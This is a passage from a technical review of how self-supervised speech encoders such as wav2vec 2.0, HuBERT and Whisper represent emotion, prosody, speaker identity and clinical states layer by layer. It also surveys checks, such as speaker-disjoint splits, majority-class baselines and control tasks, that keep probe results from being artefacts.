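Here *s* runs over all moments in the recording, and u is a vector that the probe learns along with its other parameters. With a suitable u, most of the weight could go to the "uh". But the pooling is then trained too, so a good score is weaker evidence about the encoder, and with a few hundred recordings the pooling can easily fit a chance pattern in the data. Pasad and colleagues tried something similar for single words, weighting the hidden states by the encoder's own attention, and got much the same results as with plain averages. Labels for individual syllables need no pooling. In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024) trained their probes on single hidden states.

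The next step is to fit a separate probe to each layer. A linear probe is the easiest to interpret, because it can succeed only if a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers reveals the property. The common alternative has one hidden layer:

p = softmax( W₂ max(0, W₁ h + b₁) + b₂ )

The max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe draw curved boundaries between emotions. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a hidden layer of 500 units. For eight emotions and vectors of 768 numbers, the probe then has about 389,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 6,152 for a linear one. Such a probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge, a more powerful probe makes it harder to tell whether a good score is due to the encoder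 or the probe. The choice may matter less for comparing layers. De la Fuente and Jurafsky tried both kinds and found slightly higher scores with the larger probe but a similar pattern across layers.

A comparison between layers should change only the layer. Rahul and colleagues used the same recordings, train-test split and starting weights at every layer. They also rescaled each dimension of the hidden states to a mean of zero and a variance of one, computing the scaling from the training recordings only.

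The researcher then picks the best layer on validation data, recordings kept out of both training and the final test, and reports that layer's score on the test data. Choosing the layer by its test score instead would inflate the result. Suppose all 13 layers of an encoder have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 200 recordings. Chance moves each score by about three points in either direction. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 13 would score about 75% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

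Reporting a single best layer can give a false impression of precision, even when that layer is properly chosen. Rahul and colleagues therefore also report the range of layers scoring at least 95% as high as the best one. In Gemma, a probe for the speaker's gender scored highest at layer 8, but every layer from 1 to 33 met that threshold.

Instead of choosing a layer, a researcher can combine them all in a learned weighted sum:

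h = w(0) h₀ + w(1) h₁ + … + w(*L*) h_*L*

where h_*l* is the pooled vector from layer *l* and the weights are usually positive and add up to one. This saves the search for a layer, and it suits someone who mainly wants a good emotion classifier. The weights can also serve as a rough map of where the information is, which is how *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) uses them. But a layer whose vectors contain large numbers can contribute a lot with a small weight, and two layers with the same information can share the weight in any proportion. Separate probes give a clearer answer about location.

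### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares a layer with a property without training a classifier. It takes pairs of vectors, such as a hidden state *x* and a description *y* of the same slice of sound, and measures how closely the two vary together. It starts by finding the weights *a* and *b* that give the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of *x* and a weighted sum of *y*:

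ρ₁ = max corr( *a* · *x*, *b* · *y* )

It then finds a second pair of weights that gives the highest correlation, ρ₂, while keeping the new sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It repeats this step until it has as many pairs as the shorter vector has numbers. In the standard version, the final score is the mean of all the correlations and lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose *y* consists of loudness and pitch, and a hidden state has two numbers, loudness plus pitch and loudness minus pitch. Neither number tracks pitch on its own. But half the first minus half the second equals the pitch, and half their sum equals the loudness, so both correlations are 1 and so is the score. CCA detects the information even though the encoder has spread it over several numbers.

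The weights come from an equation that a computer can solve directly:

C_xx⁻¹ C_xy C_yy⁻¹ C_yx *a* = ρ² *a*

where C_xy is the table of covariances between the numbers in *x* and those in *y*, and the other tables are defined alike. There is no learning rate to set and no decision about when to stop training. Pasad's later thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), prefers a variant called projection-weighted CCA, which replaces the plain mean with Σ αᵢ ρᵢ. The weights αᵢ add up to one and are larger for directions that account for more of the original data, so that a chance correlation between two minor directions has little effect.

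Like a linear probe, CCA detects only linear relationships. It also needs plenty of data, because with fewer examples than dimensions it can find perfect correlations in noise. A CCA score of 0.4 is harder to interpret than an accuracy of 70%, so the method is most useful for comparing layers.

### Early results for wav2vec 2.0

In 2021, Pasad and colleagues applied CCA to wav2vec 2.0 using audiobook recordings. In the 12-layer version, information about speech sounds was strongest around layers 6 and 7, and information about word meaning around layers 7 and 8. In a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, information about speech sounds peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. It dipped at layers 14 to 16, where information about word meaning peaked.

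They attribute the deeper layers' renewed similarity to the input to the training task. The network has to pick out the true sound unit for a hidden moment, so it helps if its last layers resemble the sound again. In versions trained further on transcription, the last layers no longer became more like the input again, and they became better at identifying words.

A curve can fall even when the encoder has kept the information. Every hidden state can draw on the whole recording, so information about a word may move from that word's own vectors to its neighbours'. A probe on the average of all the vectors in the recording could still find it.

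*Exploration of a Self-Supervised Speech Model* (Li, Mohamied and colleagues, 2022) probed the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 for emotion, which Pasad and colleagues did not test. It used four emotions from IEMOCAP and all eight from RAVDESS. The probe had two small hidden layers and was scored by unweighted accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each emotion.

| Input to the probe | IEMOCAP (guessing: 25%) | RAVDESS (guessing: 12.5%) |
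|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 65.2% | 70.6% |
| Last layer | 59.4% | 52.9% |
| Plain average of all layers | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| Learned weighted sum | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Best single layer, after training on 960 hours of transcripts | 65.6% | 70.4% |
| Last layer, after training on 960 hours of transcripts | 51.6% | 46.6% |

The best layer was the sixth for IEMOCAP and the fifth for RAVDESS. Accuracy fell steeply after the middle layers on RAVDESS, where the words don't indicate the emotion, but scores hardly changed until layer 11 on IEMOCAP, where the words give hints about it. Deeper layers may have lost some information about tone but gained information about the words. Training on transcripts barely affected the best layer but made the last layer much worse. Someone who uses only the last layer's output from a transcription model could therefore conclude that the model doesn't represent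 emotion, even though its middle layers contain plenty of information about it.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used CCA to compare each layer with measurements of pitch, loudness, the spectrum and voice quality (small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds). The similarities changed little from layer to layer, and the encoder seemed to encode hardly any information about voice quality. They concluded that wav2vec 2.0 discards paralinguistic information that doesn't help with recognising words. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, a doctoral thesis (Li, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion about speech models more widely. The RAVDESS result suggests this conclusion is too strong. A probe on the best layer reached 71% accuracy on eight emotions with no help from the words. Listeners in the original RAVDESS study reached 62% from the voice alone, although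 the probe had the advantage of training on labelled clips of the same two sentences.

The table also compares the best single layer with combinations of layers. On IEMOCAP, the best layer, the plain average and the weighted sum score within half a point of each other. On RAVDESS, the best layer scores two points higher than the weighted sum, but Li and colleagues appear to have chosen that layer using the same results they report, which could account for much of its lead.

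### Emotion in several languages

*Decoding Emotions* (Singh and Gupta, 2023) extended the test to eight versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, including two trained on many languages. It used seven corpora in English, French, German, Greek, Italian and Persian, with different speakers in the training and test sets. The middle layers did best, and the first and last layers did worst. For the six encoders with 24 layers, the best result came from layers 9 to 16 in 29 of 42 cases.

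On the Persian corpus, however, five of those six encoders did best at layer 8 or earlier, which Singh and Gupta don't explain. The multilingual encoders had the highest accuracy on most of the corpora, including both English ones, so training on other languages seems to help even with recognizing emotion in English.

Singh and Gupta also report that a single layer made 32% fewer errors on average than a weighted sum of all layers. That comparison probably overstates the single layer's advantage. They report the highest accuracy found across layers, apparently on the test data, so each single-layer figure is the best of 13 or 25 results, while the weighted sum has only one. The German corpus has only 535 recordings, which leaves about 107 for testing, and four of the eight encoders scored 100% on it. The single layer's advantage was greatest on the smallest corpora, where chance affects accuracy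 most. Singh and Gupta explain the advantage by saying that a weighted sum needs more data to learn good weights, which may also be true. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* claims more modestly that one layer can match all layers together for various tasks, and the results on IEMOCAP are consistent with that.

### Pitch, tempo and identity in eleven encoders

Chiu and colleagues compared emotion with five other properties in 11 self-supervised encoders, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They used TextrolSpeech, which has over 330 hours of English from 1,327 speakers. Software had labeled each recording's pitch, tempo and energy as high, normal or low. The researchers chose the best layer for each property on 23,603 validation recordings and tested it on 200 others.

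| Property | Best layer in six 12-layer encoders | Best layer in four 24-layer encoders | Best layer in the 48-layer HuBERT | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3 | 90–95% |
| Energy | 0–4 | 3–5, and 19 in wav2vec 2.0 | 12 | 67–75% |
| Speaker identity | 0–3 | 3–4, and 19 in wav2vec 2.0 | 6 | 75–100% |
| Gender | 3–4 | 4–6, and 19 in wav2vec 2.0 | 7 | 98–100% |
| Emotion | 7–11 | 9–15 | 15 | 89–94% |
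| Tempo | 8–11 | 15–24 | 48 | 83–90% |

Pitch and tempo are both parts of prosody, but pitch is easiest to read from the encoder's early layers and tempo from its late ones. This is probably because pitch can be measured from a few hundredths of a second of sound, whereas tempo depends on the number of syllables spoken, which is easy to read only after the encoder has recognised speech sounds. No single layer is therefore best for all of prosody, and researchers studying hesitant speech, which involves both slow tempo and changes in pitch, should expect to find its cues at different depths.

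For emotion, the curves were fairly flat, with shallow peaks around the middle layers. The high accuracies should be read with caution, because TextrolSpeech labels every recording from its two largest sources as neutral. The test set is also small. With 200 recordings and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about four points, so most of the differences in emotion accuracy between encoders in the last column are too small to interpret.

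Chiu and colleagues changed their conclusion about the final layers between versions of their paper, and now reject the view that these layers contain only linguistic content. In several of the larger encoders, speaker identity became harder to decode at intermediate depths and then easier again. In the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, speaker identity, gender and energy all peaked at layer 19, which would fit Pasad and colleagues' earlier finding that later layers become more like the input again.

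Other work supports the early peak well, but the late return may be specific to certain encoders. With 100 speakers, *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) found that identity was easiest to read at layer 7 of a 48-layer HuBERT, almost the same place as in the table. In a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, however, the best layer was layer 4, far from layer 19 in the table. The two studies used different recordings and perhaps different trained versions of the model. *INSPIRE* (2026) tested how well each layer of the 24-layer HuBERT and WavLM could retrieve matching recordings, and also found that speaker information peaks in the lower to middle layers and then declines.

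### Stress, accent and tone

Some uses of pitch and loudness are part of the language itself. English speakers stress one syllable of a word more than the others and accent certain words in a sentence. Saying "I *think* the train leaves at nine" can sound less sure than "I think the train leaves at *nine*". In Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, can change which word it is.

De la Fuente and Jurafsky asked where encoders represent stress, accent and tone. They studied stress and accent in 75 English telephone conversations, and tone in recordings of 50 Mandarin speakers reading sentences aloud. They compared a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English with one trained on a similar amount of Mandarin, and tested every probe on new speakers. Probes detected English stress best at layer 8 of the English encoder, English accent best at layer 9, and Mandarin tone best at layer 8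 of the Mandarin encoder.

A separate probe that estimated pitch itself did poorly at layer 7 in both encoders, just before the best layers for stress, accent and tone, so better pitch tracking doesn't explain these peaks. By that depth, the encoder seems to represent that a syllable is accented more clearly than the exact pitch that marks the accent. The same may apply to a rising, uncertain ending, but none of these studies probed for perceived certainty.

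At layer 0, the two encoders did about equally well on every task. The advantage of the matching language appeared only in the Transformer layers, so that is where knowledge of a particular language enters. Further training on transcripts improved results in the late layers, more for stress and tone than for sentence accent. Stress and tone help identify words, so keeping them is useful for transcription even though English spelling doesn't mark stress. Tone of voice helps much less, which is consistent with the drop in emotion accuracy that Li and colleagues found after the same kind of training.

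### Whisper

In *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026) tested each encoder layer of a version of Whisper adapted to Kazakh. Emotion was again easiest to read from the middle layers, although Whisper was trained to transcribe from the start, which might be expected to remove emotional information earlier. Age and gender were easy to read from every layer, and how easily speaker identity could be read varied only weakly with depth. The emotional recordings came from a corpus made for speech synthesis, so the emotion result may not extend to ordinary conversation.

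Properties that involve both words and sound seem to peak somewhat later. *WHISTRESS* (2025) describes a system that marks stressed words in transcripts. It worked better with layer 9 of a small Whisper model than with earlier layers or the final layer, 12. Disfluencies seem to follow a similar pattern. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) cites research on stuttering in which middle to late layers of Whisper best separated various disfluencies from fluent speech. Koduru and colleagues found that speaking style in audio language models was also easiest to read late in the speech encoder, at around layer 20 in Qwen2-Audio.

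*What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?* (Waheed, Atwany and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, covering ten tasks and five families of models, including Whisper, HuBERT and Qwen2-Audio. For many combinations of task and model, the best scores again came from a particular region of the network. Its stress detection task has six classes and is probably about stressed syllables, so it shouldn't count as evidence about stressed speakers.

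### Depression, sleepiness and other speaker states

Depression is the speaker state most studied layer by layer, but the evidence is weaker than for emotion. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026) used WavLM to detect depression in English and Mandarin interviews. When they trained on both languages, layer 8 of the 12-layer WavLM worked best for Mandarin, with an F1 of 0.56 for depressed speakers, compared with 0.49 for layer 6.

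The paper describes middle layers as the best for transfer between languages, but it tested only layers 6 to 9, so its results can't show that middle layers work better than earlier or later ones. The Mandarin test set contained ten people. At layer 8, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random clip from a depressed speaker above one from a healthy speaker. The confidence intervals are narrow, apparently because the calculation treats thousands of overlapping clips from those ten people as independent.

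The study's claim about model size is similarly uncertain. On the ten speakers, the method's F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.21 when it used the 24-layer WavLM, and Pattanayak and colleagues suggest that the larger model had become too specialised in English. But when they left out each of the 52 Mandarin speakers in turn, the same method did slightly better with the larger model, at 0.69 against 0.64. Speaker leakage had a much clearer effect. Allowing clips of the same person into both the training and test data raised the F1 for Mandarin from 0.63 to 0.86.

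Li, Chng and Guan (2025) suggest in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* that choosing one layer may be the wrong approach for depression. They argue that signs of depression are sparse and come from the interaction between how people speak and what they talk about. Their network sorts all 24 layers of WavLM into a shallow group and a deep group, with learned weights, and uses the deep group to pick out relevant moments in the shallow one. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.82 on the same Mandarin corpus in what they call an upper-bound evaluation. The design is reasonable for a detector but would make a poor probe, because a network that mixes every layer can't show which layers held the information.

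In *Speech Tasks Relevant to Sleepiness Determined with Deep Transfer Learning*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained a sleepiness detector on HuBERT's representations of speech from 1,828 people, but they compared speaking tasks rather than layers. Layer-by-layer studies of psychological stress and cognitive load seem to be missing as well. The middle layers would be a natural place to start for these states, but only by analogy with emotion.

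### What depends on the model and the data

The order in which properties peak is more consistent than the layer numbers. Gemma-4-12B, unusually, does all its processing of sound inside a 48-layer language model. Rahul and colleagues still found that pitch peaked first, at layer 4, followed by energy at 5, speaker identity at 6 and speech sounds at 11, although the ranges of good layers overlap. All four peaks lie in the first quarter of the network, so the middle layers are not the best ones to probe in every design. Accuracy at identifying the speaker out of 462 fell from 99.7% at layer 6 to 1.6% at layer 24, while gender remained as easy to read at the last layer as at the best one.

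What happens in an encoder's last layers depends strongly on the model. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, examined this without any labels. One of their measures is the entropy of a recording's hidden states,

E = −Σ λᵣ log λᵣ

where λᵣ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the *r*-th direction. If all the vectors point the same way, E is zero, and it grows as they spread over more directions. In HuBERT and WavLM, the entropy fell only slightly from the first layer to the last. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, it collapsed at layer 11 to nearly the level of a plain spectrogram. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 also became more sensitive to noise and to shifts in pitch.

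This matches the probing results. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 are poor for emotion, and de la Fuente and Jurafsky found a sharper late decline for stress and accent in wav2vec 2.0 than in HuBERT or WavLM. In the table from Chiu and colleagues, the 12-layer HuBERT peaks for emotion at layer 11. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda don't claim to have found the cause. The training task is an obvious possible cause, since wav2vec 2.0 has a different one from HuBERT and WavLM, but data2vec, which has yet another training task, shared the late sensitivity to noise without the collapse in entropy.

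Even with the same frozen encoder, the best layer can change with the data and the classifier. Li and colleagues found that layer 5 of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 worked best on RAVDESS, while Singh and Gupta found that layer 8 did. Studies of synthetic voice detection disagree more about the 12-layer WavLM. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) and one earlier study found that layer 4 worked best, while another earlier study chose layer 11. Past findings can therefore suggest where to look for emotion or hesitation, but each new corpus needs its own comparison of layers.

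## Checking that a probe result is not an artefact

A probe that is right 90% of the time may have found emotion in the hidden states, or it may have picked up the speaker's identity, the microphone or the words. If nine recordings in ten have the same label, it could also reach 90% by always predicting that label. The checks below each rule out one alternative explanation and are in roughly the order a researcher would run them.

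| Check | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | Score a rule that always gives the most common label | High accuracy that comes from uneven labels |
| Balanced accuracy | Average the accuracies for the separate classes | Failure on rare emotions behind success on a common one |
| Speaker-disjoint split | Test on people who are absent from training | Recognising voices |
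| Corpus-disjoint test | Test on recordings from another source | Recognising rooms, microphones or file processing |
| Transcript-only baseline | Train a classifier on the words alone | Inferring emotion from what people say |
| Acoustic-feature baseline | Train the same probe on pitch, loudness and similar measurements | Crediting the encoder with what simple measurements already provide |
| Untrained-model baseline | Probe the same network with random weights | Crediting training with what the network's structure provides |
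| Control task | Train the probe on random labels | A probe that can memorise almost anything |
| Repeated seeds and splits | Vary the starting weights and the test speakers | A lucky run |
| Correction for many layers | Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels | The best of many chance results |

### Uneven labels

A probe's accuracy should be compared with one divided by the number of classes only if all classes are equally common. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether probes on the text model GPT-2 could tell if two phrases refer to the same thing. When they gave the model random weights, every probe still scored 78%, well above the 50% expected if the two possible answers were equally common. Always giving the more common answer also scores 78%, so the probes had probably learned only to do that.

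Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = ( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_*K* ) / *K*

Here *K* is the number of classes and r_*k* is the share of recordings in class *k* that the probe labels correctly. A rule that always gives the same label is right for one class and wrong for all the others, so it scores 1/*K* however uneven the data are. In DAIC-WOZ, always answering "not depressed" is right for 70% of participants but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The drawback is that a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a test set has eight emotions but only five recordings of contempt, mislabelling one of them lowers the score by 2.5 points.

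### Familiar voices

A label that never changes for a given speaker, such as a diagnosis, makes it especially easy to mistake voice recognition for something else. A probe that recognises a familiar voice can repeat the diagnosis it learned for that person, without any information about how depression sounds. Even a linear probe can do this. Let m(*s*) be the average hidden state of speaker *s*, and let y(*s*) be 1 if the speaker is depressed and −1 if not. The probe fits every speaker's average if

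w · m(*s*) + b = y(*s*)

for all of them. The 189 participants in DAIC-WOZ give 189 equations, and with the smaller wav2vec 2.0 the probe has 769 adjustable numbers with which to solve them. A solution almost always exists, even if a coin toss decided who counts as depressed. New clips of the same people tend to lie near their averages, so the probe will often be right about those too.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect while keeping the amount of training data constant. They set aside 38 of the 189 participants for testing and built two training sets of 5,117 clips each. The first contained only clips of the other 151 participants. For the second, they replaced 714 of those clips with clips of the 38 test participants. They tested on another 714 clips of the 38 that were in neither training set.

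A linear probe on frozen wav2vec 2.0 classified depression correctly in 54% of test clips when the speakers were new and 77% when they also appeared in the training data. With familiar speakers, the researchers could also identify who was talking in 96% of clips, compared with 3% by guessing. When they trained the encoder as well, accuracy on depression was 59% for new speakers and 98% for familiar ones. If each person counts as one example, the margin of error for new speakers is about 16 points, so their accuracy figure is imprecise. The gain from familiarity is better established because both probes were tested on the same clips.

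Probes still need to be tested on new speakers after an attempt to remove speaker information. Yeh and colleagues also trained the encoder to make speakers harder to identify. Speaker identification fell from 91% to 67%, but accuracy in detecting depression stayed at 95% for familiar speakers and rose only to 62% for new ones. The same problem arises with lung disease. In *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026), the AUROC fell to 0.60 when the test speakers were new.

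Emotion labels change within a speaker, so recognising the speaker helps a probe less directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) tested seven emotion classifiers on three acted corpora, once with the same speakers in training and test and once with different ones. In every case, accuracy was lower with new speakers, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. Among the models that had learned the task well, the classifier based on frozen wav2vec 2.0 lost the least accuracy on RAVDESS and on the German corpus EMO-DB.

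| Corpus | Speakers | Frozen wav2vec 2.0, familiar speakers | Frozen wav2vec 2.0, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| SAVEE | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the losses to memorised speaker identity. That can't fully explain the loss on RAVDESS, where every actor recorded the same set of emotions, so knowing the actor doesn't reveal the label. But a probe can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. Each actor also recorded every version twice, so a random split often puts near-copies of a test clip in the training data. On SAVEE, holding out one of the four speakers leaves only three to learn from, so part of the fall in accuracy comes from less varied training data. Yeh and colleagues' design mostly avoids this problem.

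Speaker overlap between training and test sets is common in published work. According to *EMO-SUPERB*, half of earlier studies using IEMOCAP divided the recordings at random. Separating IEMOCAP's ten speakers isn't quite enough, because clips of one person often contain the voice of their conversation partner. Both partners have to be on the same side of the split.

Preparing the data can also leak information about test speakers. An earlier study of frozen wav2vec 2.0, which Baah-Mensah and Owusu re-ran, reported 75.7% on RAVDESS for new speakers, but 84.3% after rescaling the hidden states with averages from each test speaker's recordings. An assistant would not have these averages after hearing only a caller's first sentence. Some researchers also add noisy or pitch-shifted copies of recordings before splitting the data, which can put versions of the same recording in both the training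 and test sets.

### Recognising the recording

If patients were recorded in one room and healthy speakers in another, a probe can separate the groups by room acoustics, even with a speaker-disjoint split. The natural check is to train on one corpus and test on another. Accuracy usually also falls for reasons unrelated to artefacts, such as a different language or acting style, so success on a new corpus is easier to interpret than failure.

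When there is only one corpus, a researcher can remove the speech and check whether the label can still be predicted from what remains. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) did this for the Pitt corpus, whose silent segments differ so much between patients and healthy speakers that the difference is visible in a spectrogram. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

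Jouaiti and Ma (*All I Hear is Noise?*, 2026) extended the test to five clinical corpora, with new speakers in each test set. They used software to mark the non-speech parts of each recording, then gave a classifier wav2vec 2.0 vectors computed from either the full recording or the non-speech parts alone. The scores are weighted F1, which gives larger classes more weight.

| Corpus | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Parts without speech |
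|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired articulation) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extended DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The two Parkinson's corpora show that the problem isn't universal. In NeuroVoz, where speech helped, everyone was recorded in the same environment with the same equipment. The evidence from TORGO is weaker than its scores suggest, since a fifth of its 15 speakers is only three people. Breathing or faint speech may also have remained in the parts treated as silent. But the UCLASS results show directly that the vectors contain information about where a recording was made. Removing background noise with software did not reliably fix the problem, because it raised some scores and lowered others.

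### Re-reading a result on emotion

Several of these problems can combine, as in Chiu and colleagues' study of 11 encoders. For emotion, the encoders' best layers reached 91.7% to 95.7% accuracy on the validation recordings. The study's corpus, TextrolSpeech, labels all speech from its two largest sources, LibriTTS and VCTK, as neutral. The other 16% of the recordings come from five corpora of emotional speech.

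Always answering "neutral" is right at least 84% of the time, and more often if the emotional corpora include neutral recordings. *TextrolSpeech* (Ji, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), which first described the corpus, reports 42,909 emotional recordings out of 236,220, or 18%, which would lower this baseline to 82%. Either way, always answering "neutral" achieves most of the reported accuracy without using the audio.

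Chiu and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so the same speakers appear in training and validation. Each speaker in LibriTTS and VCTK also has the same emotion label in every recording, much as a patient has a fixed diagnosis in a health dataset. A probe could therefore predict "neutral" from the voice or the sound of the corpus. The researchers also tested embeddings from speaker-verification models, which are single vectors designed to tell whether two recordings come from the same person. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) points out that, for health labels, such vectors maximise the risk of confusion with speaker identity. On emotion, these embeddings reached 89.7% to 94.4%, and the best of them beat all six 12-layer speech encoders.

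Voices or recording conditions that reveal the label could explain these scores, but so could speaker embeddings that encode emotion. Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *x-vectors meet emotions*, found that a simple linear model on speaker embeddings recognised emotion well in three other corpora. *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2025) likewise found emotional style in three kinds of speaker embedding. Since people sound different when they are angry, a vector that describes a voice will often also capture some of the speaker's emotion.

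The results can't be entirely due to recognising the corpus, either. If *a* is the overall accuracy, then even a probe that never makes a mistake on LibriTTS and VCTK must label a share

r = (*a* − 0.84) / 0.16

of the other recordings correctly. That gives 48% for the lowest of the 11 encoders and 73% for the highest. Unless one label dominates the emotional corpora, the probes distinguished some emotions, at least in familiar voices. The formula also helps explain why accuracy varied so little between layers. If a layer is ten points worse on the emotional corpora, overall accuracy falls by only 1.6 points.

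The separate test set is too small to resolve this. Its 200 recordings leave a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If the mix of corpora is the same, only about 32 of those recordings would come from emotional corpora, and they would have to cover eight labels.

This reading is an untested inference from how Chiu and colleagues describe their data. They list the split by utterance and the small test set among the study's limitations. To settle the question, one would leave out LibriTTS and VCTK, take neutral and emotional speech from the same actors, test on new actors and report balanced accuracy. Running speaker embeddings through the same test would show whether the speech encoders have any advantage over them. The encoders clearly have an advantage for tempo, where they score 85% to 88% and the speaker embeddings score 67% to 69%. Software measured the tempo labels in the same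 way in every corpus.

### The words and the plain acoustics

In natural speech, a transcript can predict emotion about as well as the sound. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) tested this on MELD, a corpus of conversations with seven emotion labels. One classifier received averaged hidden states from a large wav2vec 2.0 model, and another received hidden states from a text model given an automatic transcript. The weighted F1 was 49.3% for the speech model and 51.5% for the text model. With human transcripts, the text model reached 60.9%.

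These figures don't separate the contribution of words from that of tone, because the speech model's hidden states also contain information about words. Some of its 49.3% may therefore come from words. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) found that a leading speech emotion model's success in predicting valence depended partly on linguistic knowledge. The model also seemed to associate negations with particular valence scores, so its score for a phrase like "not bad at all" might be wrong.

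A better measure of tone, called conditional probing, compares a classifier given only the transcript with one given both the transcript and the hidden states. If adding the hidden states raises the score on new speakers, the hidden states probably contain something that the text classifier couldn't find in the words. This comparison is unnecessary for RAVDESS because its speakers repeat the same sentences in different emotions.

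The same reasoning applies to pitch, loudness and other simple measurements. On the extended DAIC-WOZ, Jouaiti and Ma's classifier had a weighted F1 of 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0 and 0.75 with a standard set of 88 acoustic measurements, so wav2vec 2.0 offered no advantage over measurements that are easy to compute and interpret. Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 if the test speakers had the same mix of diagnoses as the corpus.

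### Networks that have learned almost nothing

An untrained network's output preserves much of the information in its input. Even with random weights, its filters produce different vectors for loud and quiet moments. A probe can use such differences, so a good score doesn't show that the encoder learned to represent anything.

How much this matters depends on the property. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer HuBERT and a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed them repeatedly during training. The table gives the best layer's F1 as a range across the two models.

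| Property | After 100 training steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether pitch is high or low for the speaker | About 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Where one speech sound ends and the next begins | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Which syllable has the stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Which of 38 speech sounds it is | About 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

Training lasted up to 650,000 steps, so the models had learned very little after 100. By then, a probe for relative pitch was already most of the way to its final score, while a probe for speech sounds had barely improved. Emotion and certainty depend partly on pitch and loudness, so a probe could score fairly well on them before the encoder has learned much about speech.

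Another check is to compare the speech encoder with one trained on other sounds. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) tested how HuBERT represents aspiration, the puff of air after the "p" in "pin". Probes did better than chance on the model with random weights, and almost perfectly after it was trained on either speech or other audio. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sound scenes as its baseline. If such a model matched a speech encoder on emotion, that would suggest the result reflects general learning about sound rather than anything specific to voices.

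### Control tasks and selectivity

Even when the encoder has learned a lot, a powerful probe might do much of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for text models. Their real task was to name the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "train" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags follow no rule of language, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

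selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on the first layer of the text model ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity considerably. A penalty on large weights could also help, as could fewer training sentences for this task. Dropout, the most popular method of restraint, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help.

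Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes their tags easier to memorise. Similarly, if the speaker is easy to identify from a speech layer, a probe on that layer could gain accuracy on emotion by memorising each speaker's labels.

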